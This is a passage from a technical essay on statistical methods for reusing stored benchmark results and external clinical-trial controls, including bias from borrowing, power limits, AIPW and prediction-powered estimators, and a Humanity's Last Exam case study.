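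Passing the test doesn't reduce the bias of the borrowed estimate. When old and new scores are equally noisy, the pooled baseline average is, in large samples, statistically independent of the difference between the old and new averages, which the test is based on. Among studies that pass, the bias is therefore still 6.7 points and coverage is still 85%. In studies that fail, the evaluator has only the new baseline runs, which chance has often pushed unusually far from the old data. At a true gap of 7.5 points, test-then-pool has a typical error of about 10.6 points, slightly worse than always borrowing or never borrowing, and its intervals contain the true value about 86% of the time.

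Li and colleagues are more optimistic. In their simulations, the full-data estimator was sometimes more accurate than the trial-only one when violations of mean exchangeability were weak, and the test could detect the strong violations that caused serious bias. Both findings agree with the table, but gaps between these extremes can do harm and may go undetected. In the even-split example, borrowing does harm from 7.5 points up, but the test doesn't have an 80% chance of detecting a gap until it reaches about 21 points.

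Their own application shows that passing the test can mean little. In the *Helicobacter pylori* data, they compared 180 concurrent controls with 110 external ones, obtained a p-value of 0.441 and did not reject exchangeability. Even a simple comparison of two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is at least about 14 points when cure rates are near 80%, or 17 points when they are near 50%. The treatment effect they estimated was less than 6 points.

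It is more cautious to reverse the burden of proof and borrow only with positive evidence that the old and new results are similar. *Evaluation of the Fill-it-up-design to use historical control data* describes a trial design that does this with an equivalence test on the historical and new control groups. Researchers must also fix the required variables and the inclusion criteria before they search for historical patients. In the running example, an evaluator with 50 baseline runs could never pass such a test with a margin of 7.5 points. The 90% interval that evaluators usually compare with the margin extends 12 points either way, so it cannot fit inside the margin even if the observed gap is zero.

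Another response is to estimate the gap and correct for it. Liu, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging External Controls in Clinical Trials*, argue that researchers should do this instead of testing for a gap or assuming there is none, because mean exchangeability is often implausible. But the correction needs concurrent controls, and on its own it gains no precision. If there is only one kind of item, the estimated gap is the new baseline average minus the old one, so adding it to the old average returns the new average. The old data still add some precision if the evaluator assumes a simple shape for b(X), such as the same gap on every kind of item. *Beyond Exchangeability* similarly argues that external data need not improve precision unless researchers know something about how the sources differ. Several estimators built on these ideas limit the bias, and researchers have tested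 them in clinical simulations.

Liu and colleagues also split b(X) into two parts that evaluators can investigate separately. One is a difference between the populations, such as sicker patients at one hospital even after matching on X. The other is a difference in how the two studies measured the outcome. Evaluators can separate these parts more cleanly in benchmarks than in trials, because they can rerun the old model on items it has already attempted. Any systematic gap must then come from the measurement or from a change in the model. This comparison is more sensitive, but with the 10% flip rate assumed earlier, 50 reruns would still miss a 7.5-point gap more than half the time.

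### Why borrowing cannot raise power for free

Evaluators often want to know only whether the new model beats the baseline. A false positive is declaring a win for a model that is no better, and power is the chance of detecting a real win. In the even-split example, with a 7.5-point gap between the baseline's old and new results, a test that borrows old results and is meant to have a 5% false-positive rate has a rate of about 15%. If the old data understate the baseline, nearly all of these errors favour the new model.

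An evaluator might hope for a cleverer rule, one that borrows when old and new data agree, backs off when they conflict, and so gains power without extra false positives. Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, proved that this is generally impossible. The proof is short:

1. The old data are already fixed when the new study begins. Any rule that uses them, however it adapts, is therefore a rule for turning the new data into a verdict.
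2. For many standard problems there is a uniformly most powerful test. Among all rules that use the new data and keep false positives at or below the chosen level, it has the highest power at every possible size of effect.
3. A borrowing rule that keeps false positives at that level is one of those rules, so its power cannot be higher.

The result covers one-sided tests of a single pass rate and of the difference between two normal means with a known common variance. For comparing two pass rates, it holds among unbiased tests, which are at least as likely to declare a difference when there is one as when there isn't. *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2025) restates the limit for two-arm trials that borrow external controls, and adds that the usual robust methods limit the damage from conflicting data but still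 involve trade-offs.

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues illustrate the proof with a planned trial of 40 children. The drug is uninteresting if 20% or fewer respond, and the best test declares success at 13 or more responders, with a false-positive rate of 4.3%. In an earlier trial, 12 of 40 adults responded to the same drug. Borrowing this result amounts to requiring fewer responders among the children. If the threshold drops to 12, the binomial formula gives a power of 56% instead of 42% at a true response rate of 30%, but the false-positive rate doubles to almost 9%. Choosing a less strict test would have given the same trade-off without the adult data.

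There is one exception, and it covers the 44% cut in variance calculated earlier. Power can rise while false positives stay under control if the old data count as random draws from the same distribution as the new baseline runs, and the evaluator averages the error rate over both. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues consider this rare in practice. An AI evaluator can come closer to it than a hospital can, because rerunning a model with fixed weights on the same items, with the same harness, settings and grader, repeats the old experiment. When the data don't meet this condition, they recommend replacing strict error control with a more suitable criterion. For example, an evaluator could report that the false-positive rate is 5% with no gap, 9% with a gap of 5 points and 15% with a gap of 7.5 points, and argue for the gap that seems plausible.

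### Using earlier models in place of the new one

The analysis so far uses the old results only for the baseline. An evaluator who also uses them to estimate the new model's own score relies on cross-model exchangeability. In that case, b(X) measures how much better or worse the new model is than its predecessors at the same X, which is usually what the evaluation is meant to find out.

Suppose the new model would truly pass 80% of the bank. The evaluator runs it on 100 random items and observes 80%, with a standard error of 4 points. Earlier models average 60%, and because there are so many stored results, that average has a standard error of only 0.5 points. Precision weighting, the standard way to combine two estimates of one quantity, weights each by one over its variance:

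(80/4² + 60/0.5²) / (1/4² + 1/0.5²) = 60.3%.

The 100 new runs get about 1.5% of the weight. The combined estimate has a standard error of 0.5 points and a 95% interval of 59.3% to 61.3%, so even the upper end is about 19 points below the true value. The new runs alone would have given an interval of about 72% to 88%.

Matching on covariates does not reduce the bias, because the earlier models attempted the same item bank and the mix of items is already identical. Suppose the earlier models passed 80% of the easy half and 40% of the hard half, and the new model passes 95% and 65%. Gaps of 15 and 25 points remain even after perfect matching.

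In this example, a preliminary test would almost certainly detect the conflict, since the two averages differ by about five standard errors. Smaller improvements are easier to miss. If the new model's true score is 66%, the test detects the difference only about a quarter of the time. The combined estimate is then about 60.1%, and the upper end of its interval is roughly 5 points below the true score. The method works only when the new model performs like the old ones, and it tends to understate any difference between them.

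Li and colleagues use an exchangeability assumption for the new treatment when they extend the trial's result to patients at the other hospital, meaning they assume that it would work equally well, given X, in both groups of patients. They do not assume that it works as well as the old treatment.

### Pocock's conditions applied to benchmarks

Pocock's 1976 paper lists six conditions for borrowing historical controls, which Hatswell and colleagues reproduce in full. The table pairs each condition with a counterpart for benchmarks.

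| Pocock's condition | Counterpart for a stored baseline | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| The historical group received the same precisely defined standard treatment as the new controls | Same model version, tools and reasoning budget | A silent update, or new access to web search |
| It took part in a recent study with the same eligibility rules | Recent runs on the same items | The benchmark's makers revised or removed items |
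| The methods of evaluation were the same | Same grader and scoring rule | A different model judges the answers |
| Important patient characteristics have a comparable distribution | Comparable mix of difficulty, subject and format | The old data contain no long agentic tasks |
| The same organisation did the study, with largely the same investigators | Same testing team, prompts and harness | Developers ran the old tests, outsiders the new ones |
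| Nothing else suggests that results would differ | No contamination, and no selection of items by earlier results | Answers have since appeared online |

Hatswell and colleagues note that historical data only occasionally meet Pocock's six conditions exactly. According to *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making*, Pocock meant them for adding a historical group to randomised concurrent controls, so meeting all six would not justify dropping the new baseline runs. The conditions also apply only to the control group, so they would not let a researcher count patients who took the old drug as evidence of how well the new one works. An evaluator does the equivalent by averaging earlier models' results into a new model's score.

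In medicine, the bias tends to favour the new treatment. *A roadmap to using historical controls in clinical trials* reports that untreated historical patients have had worse outcomes than the current control group in a randomised trial, possibly because current trials have better supportive care, stricter entry criteria and more sensitive diagnosis. Prompts, harnesses and tools for AI models have similarly improved, so stored scores will often understate what an old model could do today and make the new one look better by comparison. The bias can reverse when a benchmark's makers remove questions that most models now answer correctly, because the old averages then overstate the old models' performance on the remaining questions.

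### From 8% to 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam

Results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, show most of these causes at once. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) reported 8.0% for OpenAI's o1, the best score on the full set. A smaller model, o3-mini, got 13.4% on the questions without images. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools. Averaging the old results into Fable 5.2's score would make no sense, but differences between the models do not account for all of the 66-point gap.

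A model's score can depend on whether it is allowed to use tools. Phan and colleagues describe a standard prompt that asks for reasoning and a final answer, and mention no tools. R&D World (2026) collected developers' scores for four recent models with and without tools. Tools added 5.5 points for Mythos 5, 7.9 for Mythos Preview, 8.1 for Opus 4.8 and 10.8 for GPT-5.5. Tools probably explain a small part of the rise in scores since 2025, since Mythos 5 reached 59.0% without them. But they can change the ranking of models with close scores. Mythos 5 leads Mythos Preview by 2.2 points without tools and trails it by 0.2 with them. Because the effect varies between models, an evaluator cannot remove it by adding a constant to the old scores.

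A model usually scores higher with a larger reasoning budget, meaning that it may write more before answering, and budgets have grown. A stored score is therefore hard to interpret without its budget. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of Anthropic's test report for Mythos Preview, gives a limit of 3 million tokens (word fragments) for the run with tools. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 produced 275 million tokens on the nine benchmarks of the Artificial Analysis index, almost four times the median for competing systems.

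Phan and colleagues used o3-mini to judge whether an answer matched the reference, while Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 for Mythos Preview. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which describes software for running many benchmarks in a common format, reports a test on 249 of the questions with GPT-5 as the judge. The change of judge is a larger concern than the smaller number of questions, because a more lenient judge would raise every score and adding questions would not average that out. Using fewer questions adds more noise than bias here, since the researchers drew 10% from every category.

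*Prompts and harness.* Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models and warn that these may differ in reasoning effort, prompt, judge, harness and benchmark version. Citing earlier work, they say that random variation between runs changes scores by 1 to 3 points and a different harness changes them by more than 5. A 5-point harness effect is below the break-even gap of 7.5 points in the study with 100 new runs, but twice the break-even gap in the study with 1,000.

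When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic's safeguards passed requests to the older Opus 4.8 in about 8% of tasks. These were mostly science questions from benchmarks that included Humanity's Last Exam. A baseline for Fable 5 that uses this score therefore mixes results from two models. If Anthropic later relaxes the safeguards, the score will change even though the underlying model has not.

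*Contamination.* A model may have seen the questions in training or may find the answers while searching the web. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss the benchmark, had Opus 4.6 read every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if the model had retrieved it from such a source. A tester who skipped these steps could get a higher score from the same model. Even with frozen weights, an old model with live web access can find answers that were posted after it was first tested. Phan and colleagues keep a private set of questions to check for memorised answers. Whether contamination counts as bias depends on the estimand, because a memorised answer is still a pass on the fixed bank but is weak evidence of how the model would do on fresh questions.

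*Selection by earlier results.* The benchmark's makers accepted an exact-answer question only if the leading models of the time failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if those models did worse on average than random guessing. They logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review. Models of that generation score low partly because the questions were selected this way. Phan and colleagues attribute the scores above zero partly to chance, since a model that failed a question once can guess it correctly later. An evaluator who used the screening attempts as baseline results would therefore find a gap between old and new results even for an unchanged model.

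*New skills and missing overlap.* No result from early 2025 used web search with a budget of 3 million tokens. As with the output limits in the earlier example, the evaluator can borrow the earlier results only by leaving these settings out of X, which moves their effect into b(X). Earlier scores are also a poor guide to which hard questions a new model will pass. The eight models that Phan and colleagues tested scored so low that, even if no two of them passed the same question, together they passed less than half of the bank. If the bank has not changed, at least a quarter of it must consist of questions that Fable 5.2 passed and all eight earlier models failed. In the old table, these questions have the same row of eight failures as every other question that none of the eight passed.

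## Theory: using old results only as predictions, corrected by a random sample

An evaluator who had used the early results on Humanity's Last Exam in place of new measurements would have been wrong about Fable 5.2 by tens of points. The evaluator can avoid this error by using the same results only as predictions, running the new model on a random sample of items, and correcting the average prediction by the average error on that sample. Bad predictions then fail to make the estimate more precise, but they do not bias it.

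### The estimator

Let f_j be the prediction for item j. The simplest rule sets f_j to the share of earlier models that passed the item. If the evaluator draws n items uniformly from a bank of N, the AIPW estimate of the bank score is

(mean of z in the sample) + (mean of f over the bank) − (mean of f in the sample).

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) introduced this estimator to benchmark prediction. Its formula averages the predictions over the unsampled items and multiplies by a factor, but it simplifies to the one above.

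In the earlier example, a new model would pass 80% of a bank on which its predecessors average 60%. Suppose the 100 sampled items happen to be easy, so that the predictions average 63% in the sample, and the new model passes 83 of them. The estimate is 83 + 60 − 63 = 80%. The formula subtracts the 3 points by which the sample was easier than the bank. Precision weighting, which treated the old results as measurements of the new model, gave 60.3%.

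To see why the estimate is unbiased, let π_j be the probability that item j enters the sample. The general form is

(1/N) · [sum of f_j over the bank + sum of (z_j − f_j)/π_j over the sample].

Item j always contributes its prediction f_j. If it is sampled, which happens with probability π_j, it also contributes (z_j − f_j)/π_j. Its expected contribution is therefore f_j + π_j · (z_j − f_j)/π_j = z_j, and the average of these over the bank is the true score θ. The prediction cancels whatever its value, so the proof doesn't assume that the new model resembles earlier ones. It does require that every π_j is known and above zero, and that every f_j is fixed before the evaluator draws the sample. In double-robustness terms, the propensity model is correct by design because the evaluator sets the sampling probabilities, so errors in the outcome model don't bias the estimate.

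Uniform sampling sets every π_j to n/N and gives the simpler formula. Evaluators can also choose unequal probabilities to run more of the items whose results are hard to predict.

### How much precision the predictions add

The estimate varies from sample to sample only because the prediction errors z_j − f_j vary from item to item. Adding the same number to every prediction leaves that variation unchanged. The estimate is therefore no less precise if the earlier models were uniformly 20 points weaker, although a gap of that kind biased the borrowed estimates. For a given sample size, precision depends on how well the predictions separate the items the new model passes from those it fails.

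Suppose the evaluator multiplies every prediction by a coefficient c. Write V_z and V_f for the variances of scores and predictions over the bank, C for their covariance and ρ for their correlation. The variance of the errors is

V_z − 2cC + c²V_f.

This variance is smallest at c = C/V_f, where it equals V_z(1 − ρ²). With that coefficient, n runs are as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) uniformly sampled items. Wu and colleagues prefer this number, the effective sample size, to interval width as a measure of success because it translates directly into runs saved.

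The table shows the formula's results for 100 runs when the evaluator predicts from a single earlier model and both models pass half of the bank. The last column shows the results when the evaluator uses the earlier model's passes and fails as predictions without rescaling them (c = 1).

| Items on which the models agree | Correlation | Standard error, best coefficient (points) | Effective sample size, best coefficient | Effective sample size, copied results |
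|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5.0 | 100 | 50 |
| 65% | 0.3 | 4.8 | 110 | 71 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 4.3 | 133 | 100 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 3.6 | 196 | 167 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 2.2 | 526 | 500 |

The gain depends on the square of the correlation, so weak predictions add little. A correlation of 0.3 saves about 10 runs, while 0.7 nearly doubles the effective sample size. If a new model succeeds and fails on different items from its predecessors, the correlation moves towards zero and the estimate becomes no more precise than one from plain random sampling. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of 11 methods, the gain shrank when the new models were stronger than all the earlier ones.

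Humanity's Last Exam shows how small the maximum gain can be. A rule that uses only the eight early models' results has to give the same prediction for every question that all eight failed, which is more than half of the bank. Even if Fable 5.2, which scored 74.2%, passed every question that at least one of the eight had passed, the correlation between the predictions and its results would be below 0.59. In that case, 100 runs would give at most the precision of 153 runs without predictions. If the eight models had passed only a fifth of the questions between them, that figure would be about 110.

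For the score on a fixed bank, the factor 1 − ρ² holds however many of the questions the evaluator runs, because running more of them reduces the variance of both methods by the same proportion. For generalized accuracy, the factor is 1 − ρ²(1 − n/N), because predictions cannot remove the noise that comes from the benchmark makers' particular selection of questions. The difference between the two factors is negligible for 100 items out of 10,000. With 100 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond and a correlation of 0.7, the effective sample size is 132 for generalized accuracy, compared with 196 for the fixed-bank score.

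The same reduction applies when the evaluator compares the new model with an earlier model that has results for every item in the bank. With 100 runs of the new model, predictions with a correlation of 0.7 reduce the standard error of the difference from 5 points to 3.6. If the evaluator uses the earlier model's results as the predictions, with c = 1, the estimated difference is the average item-by-item difference in the sample, known as a paired comparison.

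### Badly scaled predictions

The last column of the table shows that predictions can make the estimate less precise. When two models agree on 65% of items and the earlier model's results are copied as predictions, 100 runs give only as much precision as 71 would without predictions. Copied results are overconfident because they predict a pass or a fail with certainty, when the evidence supports pass probabilities of about 65% and 35%. In general, unscaled predictions raise the variance if their standard deviation is more than 2ρ times that of the actual scores. Well-calibrated probabilities never raise it, because the coefficient that minimizes the variance is 1 for them.

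In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) estimate the coefficient from the data. For a bank score, this means dividing the covariance of scores and predictions in the sample by the variance of the predictions. They prove that in large samples the result is never less precise than the sample mean alone. In one of their simulations, the predictions are the outcomes, which have a variance of 1, plus noise. When the noise also has a variance of 1, unscaled predictions are no more precise than the sample mean alone, while by the formula above a coefficient of 0.5 halves the variance of the estimate. When the noise has a variance of 4, unscaled predictions give four times the variance of the sample mean alone, while a coefficient of 0.2 gives 20% less.

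Estimating one coefficient from 100 items adds about 1% to the variance, so an evaluator with useless predictions ends up with the equivalent of 99 runs. Because this loss is so small, there is little reason not to estimate the coefficient.

An evaluator may have several sets of predictions, perhaps one from old results and another from a language model that reads the questions. *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues) computes an AIPW estimate from each set and averages them, with weights that sum to 1 and minimise the estimated variance. The average is itself an AIPW estimate with blended predictions, so it is still protected against bias, and in large samples it is at least as precise as the best individual estimate. In survey experiments cut down to 75 participants, adding language models' predictions reduced the number of people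 needed to match the precision of ordinary AIPW by up to 20%.

### When the rule learns from the new sample

A rule based only on earlier models' results is fixed before the new model runs, so the proof of unbiasedness applies without changes. Evaluators usually want to fit the rule to the new model's results too. Zhang and colleagues fit a separate ridge regression (a linear regression that penalises large coefficients) for each new model. It predicts the model's result on an item from earlier models' results on the same item, and they fit it on the same 50 sampled items that they use for the correction.

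If the prediction rule is fitted to the same sample used to correct it, each sampled item's prediction depends on that item's own result, and the proof fails. In the extreme case, a regression on the results of 100 earlier models can exactly reproduce the new model's results on 100 sampled items. Every error in the sample is then zero, so the correction is also zero. The estimate is just the rule's average prediction for the bank, with an apparent standard error of zero.

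Simple rules are much less risky. The errors of a regression with an ordinary intercept always average zero in the sample used to fit it, so the correction is again zero, but the intercept already accounts for the average gap between old and new models. The remaining bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the standard error, so the estimator can still be consistent, as Zhang and colleagues describe theirs.

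Fitting too many predictors harms the confidence interval more than the estimate. Suppose an evaluator uses ordinary regression to fit 50 irrelevant predictors to 100 results. The errors in the sample have about half the variance of the scores, so the interval is narrower than the one from plain sampling. But the estimate's true variance is about double that of the plain sample mean, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true score only about two thirds of the time.

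Cross-fitting solves this by never letting an item influence its own prediction. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, write out the procedure for human ratings of AI outputs. For a sample of 100 benchmark items it could run as follows:

1. Split the sample at random into five groups of 20.
2. Set one group aside and fit the rule on the other 80 items.
3. Average the rule's predictions over the bank, and add its average error on the 20 items set aside.
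4. Do the same for each group, then average the five estimates and their estimated variances.

With the 50 irrelevant predictors, the errors on the items set aside would vary more than the scores themselves, so the evaluator would see that the rule was useless. With cross-fitting, each rule learns from only 80 items instead of 100. Also, in a fixed bank of 10,000 items, the 20 items set aside are a random sample of only the 9,920 that did not train the rule. If the bank is small enough for this to matter, the evaluator can estimate the average over the items that did not train the rule and then add in the 80 known results.

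Wu and colleagues achieve the same goal with a different method. They run one item at a time and update their predictions after every answer, but they calculate each correction using a prediction made before that item's answer came in. Their estimate is exactly unbiased for any number of runs.

### Prediction-powered inference

In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) gave this approach the name most machine-learning researchers use. They start with a small set of cases with measured outcomes, a large set without, and a model that predicts outcomes for both. They estimate a mean as the average prediction in the large set minus the average prediction error in the small one. They note that survey statisticians have long used this as the difference estimator, and that its correction resembles the one in AIPW. They extended it to medians, regression coefficients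 and other quantities, with any black-box model as the predictor. An appendix covers a fixed population from which the researcher measures a uniform random subset, as an evaluator with an item bank would.

In one example, they used past data much as an evaluator would. They trained a model on one year's US census records and used it to predict who in California had private health insurance the following year. With the corrected predictions, they needed 5,569 measured outcomes to detect a relationship between income and insurance, 16% fewer than the 6,653 they needed without predictions. Treating the predictions as if they were data produced an interval that did not contain the true value.

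*Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) confirms that prediction-powered intervals have the right coverage. It also finds that an earlier method for analysing predicted outcomes has the right coverage only under very strong assumptions, such as the prediction model exactly matching the true relationship between covariates and outcomes. Training the prediction model on the same population was not enough. Cross-model exchangeability is a similarly strong assumption.

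Most applications of this method to AI use a language model to rate outputs and correct its ratings with a small number of human ratings. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists eight such papers. Here, earlier models' stored results replace the language model's ratings, and runs of the new model replace the human ratings.

### Prognostic adjustment in trials

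Medical statisticians have a similar method for comparing two treatments. In *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment*, Schuler, Walsh and colleagues (2021) train a model on historical patients who received standard care. The model predicts a patient's outcome from facts recorded before treatment. They compute this prediction, called the prognostic score, for everyone in the new trial and include it as a covariate in the regression that estimates the treatment effect. The historical patients' outcomes are used only to train the model. Because randomisation balances the scores between the two arms on average, a poor prognostic model cannot bias the comparison towards either treatment.

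With an even split and the same correlation in both arms, their variance formula simplifies to the usual one, in which adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². Because adjustment reduces the noise in both arms, its savings are not capped at 50%, as those from external controls are. However, high correlations are hard to get in medicine. Matching the 44% reduction from 400 external controls would take a correlation of about 0.66. Schuler and colleagues expect realistic prognostic models to make trials 10% to 30% smaller, which corresponds to correlations between about 0.32 and 0.55. Truly exchangeable controls can therefore save more. But if the baseline has drifted by 7.5 points, those 400 controls bias the estimated lead by 6.7 points, while the adjusted trial is only somewhat less precise than planned.

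A similar scaling problem arises here. When the two arms differ in size, a regression that gives the prognostic score the same slope in both can be less precise than no adjustment. Allowing a different slope in each arm removes this risk in large samples.

Planners need a value for ρ before the trial starts, and Schuler and colleagues suggest estimating it from an earlier control group that was not used to train the prognostic model. An AI evaluator could similarly hold out the most recent earlier model, predict its results from those of the other earlier models, and measure the correlation between the predicted and actual results. This estimate will be too high if the new model differs more from its predecessors than the held-out model did.

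Liao, Højbjerre-Frandsen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Prognostic Adjustment with Efficient Estimators to Unbiasedly Leverage Historical Data* that a prognostic score learned from historical patients contains no new information about a trial patient, because it is a function of covariates that the trial already records. The score therefore cannot lower the efficiency bound for the trial alone; lowering it takes an assumption like the mean exchangeability of Li and colleagues. The score still helps fit the outcome model, especially when the trial is small and the relationship between covariates and outcomes is complicated. If the historical population differs from the trial's, the score helps less, but the estimate remains unbiased.

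With benchmarks, unlike clinical trials, the gain from old results need not shrink as the new sample grows. A new model is tested on the same items that earlier models attempted, whereas a new trial enrolls different patients from the historical ones. Each item's record of past passes and fails is therefore a covariate that new data on other items cannot supply.

### What the new sample must satisfy

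The guarantee comes entirely from the new sample, so the evaluator has to keep that sample free of the problems that were tolerable in the old data.

The sample has to be random, and it has to stay random after the runs finish. Suppose 10 of 100 runs crash and the evaluator drops them, but the model would have failed all 10 items. If it passes 72 of the other 90, the observed pass rate is 80% when it should be 72%. Old results correct this error only to the extent that they predicted those failures. Guerdan and colleagues show that, similarly, when human raters skip sensitive content, prediction-powered intervals miss the true value far too often. Their remedy reweights the ratings that were collected, and it works if either the weights or the outcome model is good enough. It also assumes that people with the same characteristics would rate the same content alike in both populations, so it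 again relies on an assumption very close to exchangeability.

The new runs must use the settings that the evaluator cares about, because nothing corrects errors in those runs. For example, if a lenient grader scores the sample, the estimate converges to the score that grader would have given on the whole bank. Old results can come from any harness, reasoning budget or grader, because the correction removes whatever error they introduce.

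The sampled items also have to come from the question bank that the evaluator wants to estimate performance on. A sample of a benchmark's public questions can only support an estimate for the public questions, even if the evaluator has predictions for the private ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to a target population with a different mix of covariates from the sampled one, but the researcher must know how the mix differs and assume that outcomes depend on the covariates in the same way in both populations.

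Evaluators should normally fix the number of runs in advance, because someone who keeps adding runs until the new model appears to win will declare too many wins. *CELEUS* (2026), a paper on intervals that remain valid while results come in, notes that the classical prediction-powered interval does not cover repeated checking during a test. Later methods allow continuous monitoring.

The usual confidence interval relies on a normal approximation, which can fail when predictions are so good that the sample contains few errors. If copied results are right on 99% of items, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no errors, and the formula then gives a standard error of zero. Intervals with guarantees for finite samples exist, but simple versions can be too wide to be useful. Wu and colleagues calculate that one standard bound, applied to their method with 1,200 runs, would give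 an interval extending 157 percentage points either side of the estimate.

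## Simulations and reanalysed clinical trials

The figures so far for external controls mostly come from formulas. Statisticians have also tested the estimators on simulated data, where they know the true effect, and on real trials, where they can compare the results with and without the external patients. All this evidence comes from medicine and job training, and none from AI benchmarks.

### Simulations with comparable sources

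Li and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 records each. About half the records came from the trial, and about half of the trial's patients received the new treatment. Mean exchangeability held, so only the working models could be wrong. The table shows how often the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect.

| Working models | Trial data only | With external controls |
|---|---|---|
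| Both sets right | 95.5% | 95.4% |
| Only the outcome models right | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| Only the propensity models right | 96.0% | 95.6% |
| Both sets wrong | 9.6% | 3.1% |

The first three rows confirm double robustness, and the estimates with external controls also varied less. When both sets were wrong, the external controls reduced the bias in these simulations, but the intervals missed the true effect more often because they were narrower. Using a constant in place of the correct variance ratio made little difference.

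The 9.6% figure overstates the risk for a randomised study. The trial-only estimate fails this badly only if the analyst gets the treatment propensity score wrong, and an evaluator who assigns items to models at random knows that score. The evaluator always has to estimate the selection propensity score, which is unknown.

Valancius and colleagues simulated trials with 150 patients, two thirds of them on the new treatment, and 50 external controls. With incorrect linear models for both outcomes and selection, borrowing raised the mean squared error from 0.34 to 0.42 and lowered coverage from 96% to 86%. With random forests, a flexible machine-learning method, for both, borrowing lowered the mean squared error from 0.32 to 0.21, and coverage was 96%, compared with 95% for the trial alone. Power gains in that setting ranged from 13% to 65%, and false positives stayed at or below 5%. These results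 are consistent with the proof by Kopp-Schneider and colleagues that borrowing cannot raise power without also raising false positives, because the simulations drew new, exchangeable external patients each time, which is the exception to that proof.

### Two reanalysed trials

The outcome in the first trial, the *Helicobacter pylori* study, was whether treatment cured the infection. The second trial tested risdiplam, a drug for spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease. The outcome was the change in a motor function score after a year. Valancius and colleagues added patients who had received a placebo in an earlier trial of a different drug.

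| | *H. pylori* | Spinal muscular atrophy |
|---|---|---|
| Trial patients | 362 | 159 |
| Concurrent controls | 180 | about 53 |
| External controls | 110 | 48 |
| Effect, trial only | 5.4 percentage points | 2.33 points on the scale |
| Effect with external controls | 5.8 percentage points | 1.92 points on the scale |
| Variance relative to trial only | 82% | 69% |
| Variance predicted by the simple formula | 81% | 68% |
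| p-value, trial only | 0.110 | 0.002 |
| p-value with external controls | 0.073 | 0.003 |

The prediction uses the simplified formula from the theory of borrowing, in which each external control counts as one more concurrent control. It assumes that patients in the two sources are alike and that outcomes vary equally in both arms. The close match suggests that an evaluator can estimate the gain in precision in advance from the numbers of records alone.

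In the *H. pylori* trial, borrowing from external patients increased precision about as much as recruiting 78 more patients would have. The p-value fell partly because the standard error was smaller and partly because the estimate was higher. Had the estimate stayed at 5.4 points, the p-value would have been about 0.088. Li and colleagues reject the hypothesis of no benefit at the 10% level, but they could not reject it at 5% with either analysis. When they used only half of the external patients, the variance was 92% of the trial-only figure.

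Li and colleagues' exchangeability test gave a p-value of 0.441, which makes very large differences between the hospitals unlikely, but the test could easily have missed a 10-point gap in cure rates. Since external patients made up 38% of the controls, such a gap would bias the estimated effect by 3.8 points, about two thirds of the reported benefit. The test may also be unable to detect a gap that is the same for every patient. They describe it as a test for interactions between the data source and the covariates, so it would miss such a gap if the model includes a separate term for the source and the test doesn't cover that term.

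In the risdiplam trial, the interval narrowed, but the evidence for the drug did not get stronger, because the estimate also fell by 0.41 points. Chance could easily explain this fall, since its standard error is about 0.43 if the sources are exchangeable. Taken at face value, the fall implies that the external patients did about 0.9 points better than comparable trial controls, but the 95% interval runs from 0.9 points worse to 2.6 points better. The upper end of that interval exceeds the drug's estimated effect. Valancius and colleagues also compared controls with similar selection propensity scores and found the results consistent with exchangeability, but warned that such checks may have little power in small samples.

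### Generated control patients

Some researchers have proposed completing a control group with artificial patients. Fernandes, Porcher and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Virtual-Control-Augmented Trials for Reproducing Treatment Effects from Original RCTs*, tested this on two completed stroke trials with 19,435 and 3,035 patients. They pretended that recruitment to the control group had stopped early, trained a generative model on the controls already recruited, and used it to generate the rest.

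In the larger trial, the treatment had reduced death or dependency at 14 days by 1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.4. When the first 10% of the trial's controls were real and the rest artificial, the estimate became an increase of 0.4 points. With 50% real controls, it was a reduction of 2.1 points. The reported standard error was 1.4 points in every case, as if all the patients had been real. Fernandes and colleagues then repeated the analysis with 1,000 random selections of real controls. Up to 64% of the estimates were statistically significant, although the original trial had found no significant effect.

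A generator trained on a small sample of patients reproduces that sample's chance errors, and the analysis then counts the artificial patients as new evidence. When 10% of the controls are real, the true standard error of the control group's average is about three times the calculated value. An evaluator would make the same mistake by running a model on 100 items, predicting its results on the other 9,900, and reporting a standard error as if all 10,000 had been run. The artificial patients were generated from the trial's own data, so the study is not evidence against real external controls.

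### When borrowing loses precision

Adding external controls can make an estimate less precise, even when the sources are comparable. Dai, Ying and colleagues (2025) show in *Incorporating External Controls for Estimating the Average Treatment Effect on the Treated* that this can happen to the standard doubly robust estimator when one of its working models is wrong. Double robustness keeps the estimate centred on the true value but does not limit its variance.

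Suppose an evaluator has 50 concurrent and 400 external controls, and a bad selection model gives ten of the external records 80% of the total weight. The weighted average has about three times the variance of the average of the 50 concurrent controls alone. If the outcome model is right, the estimate is still unbiased, so its average over many studies would not reveal the problem.

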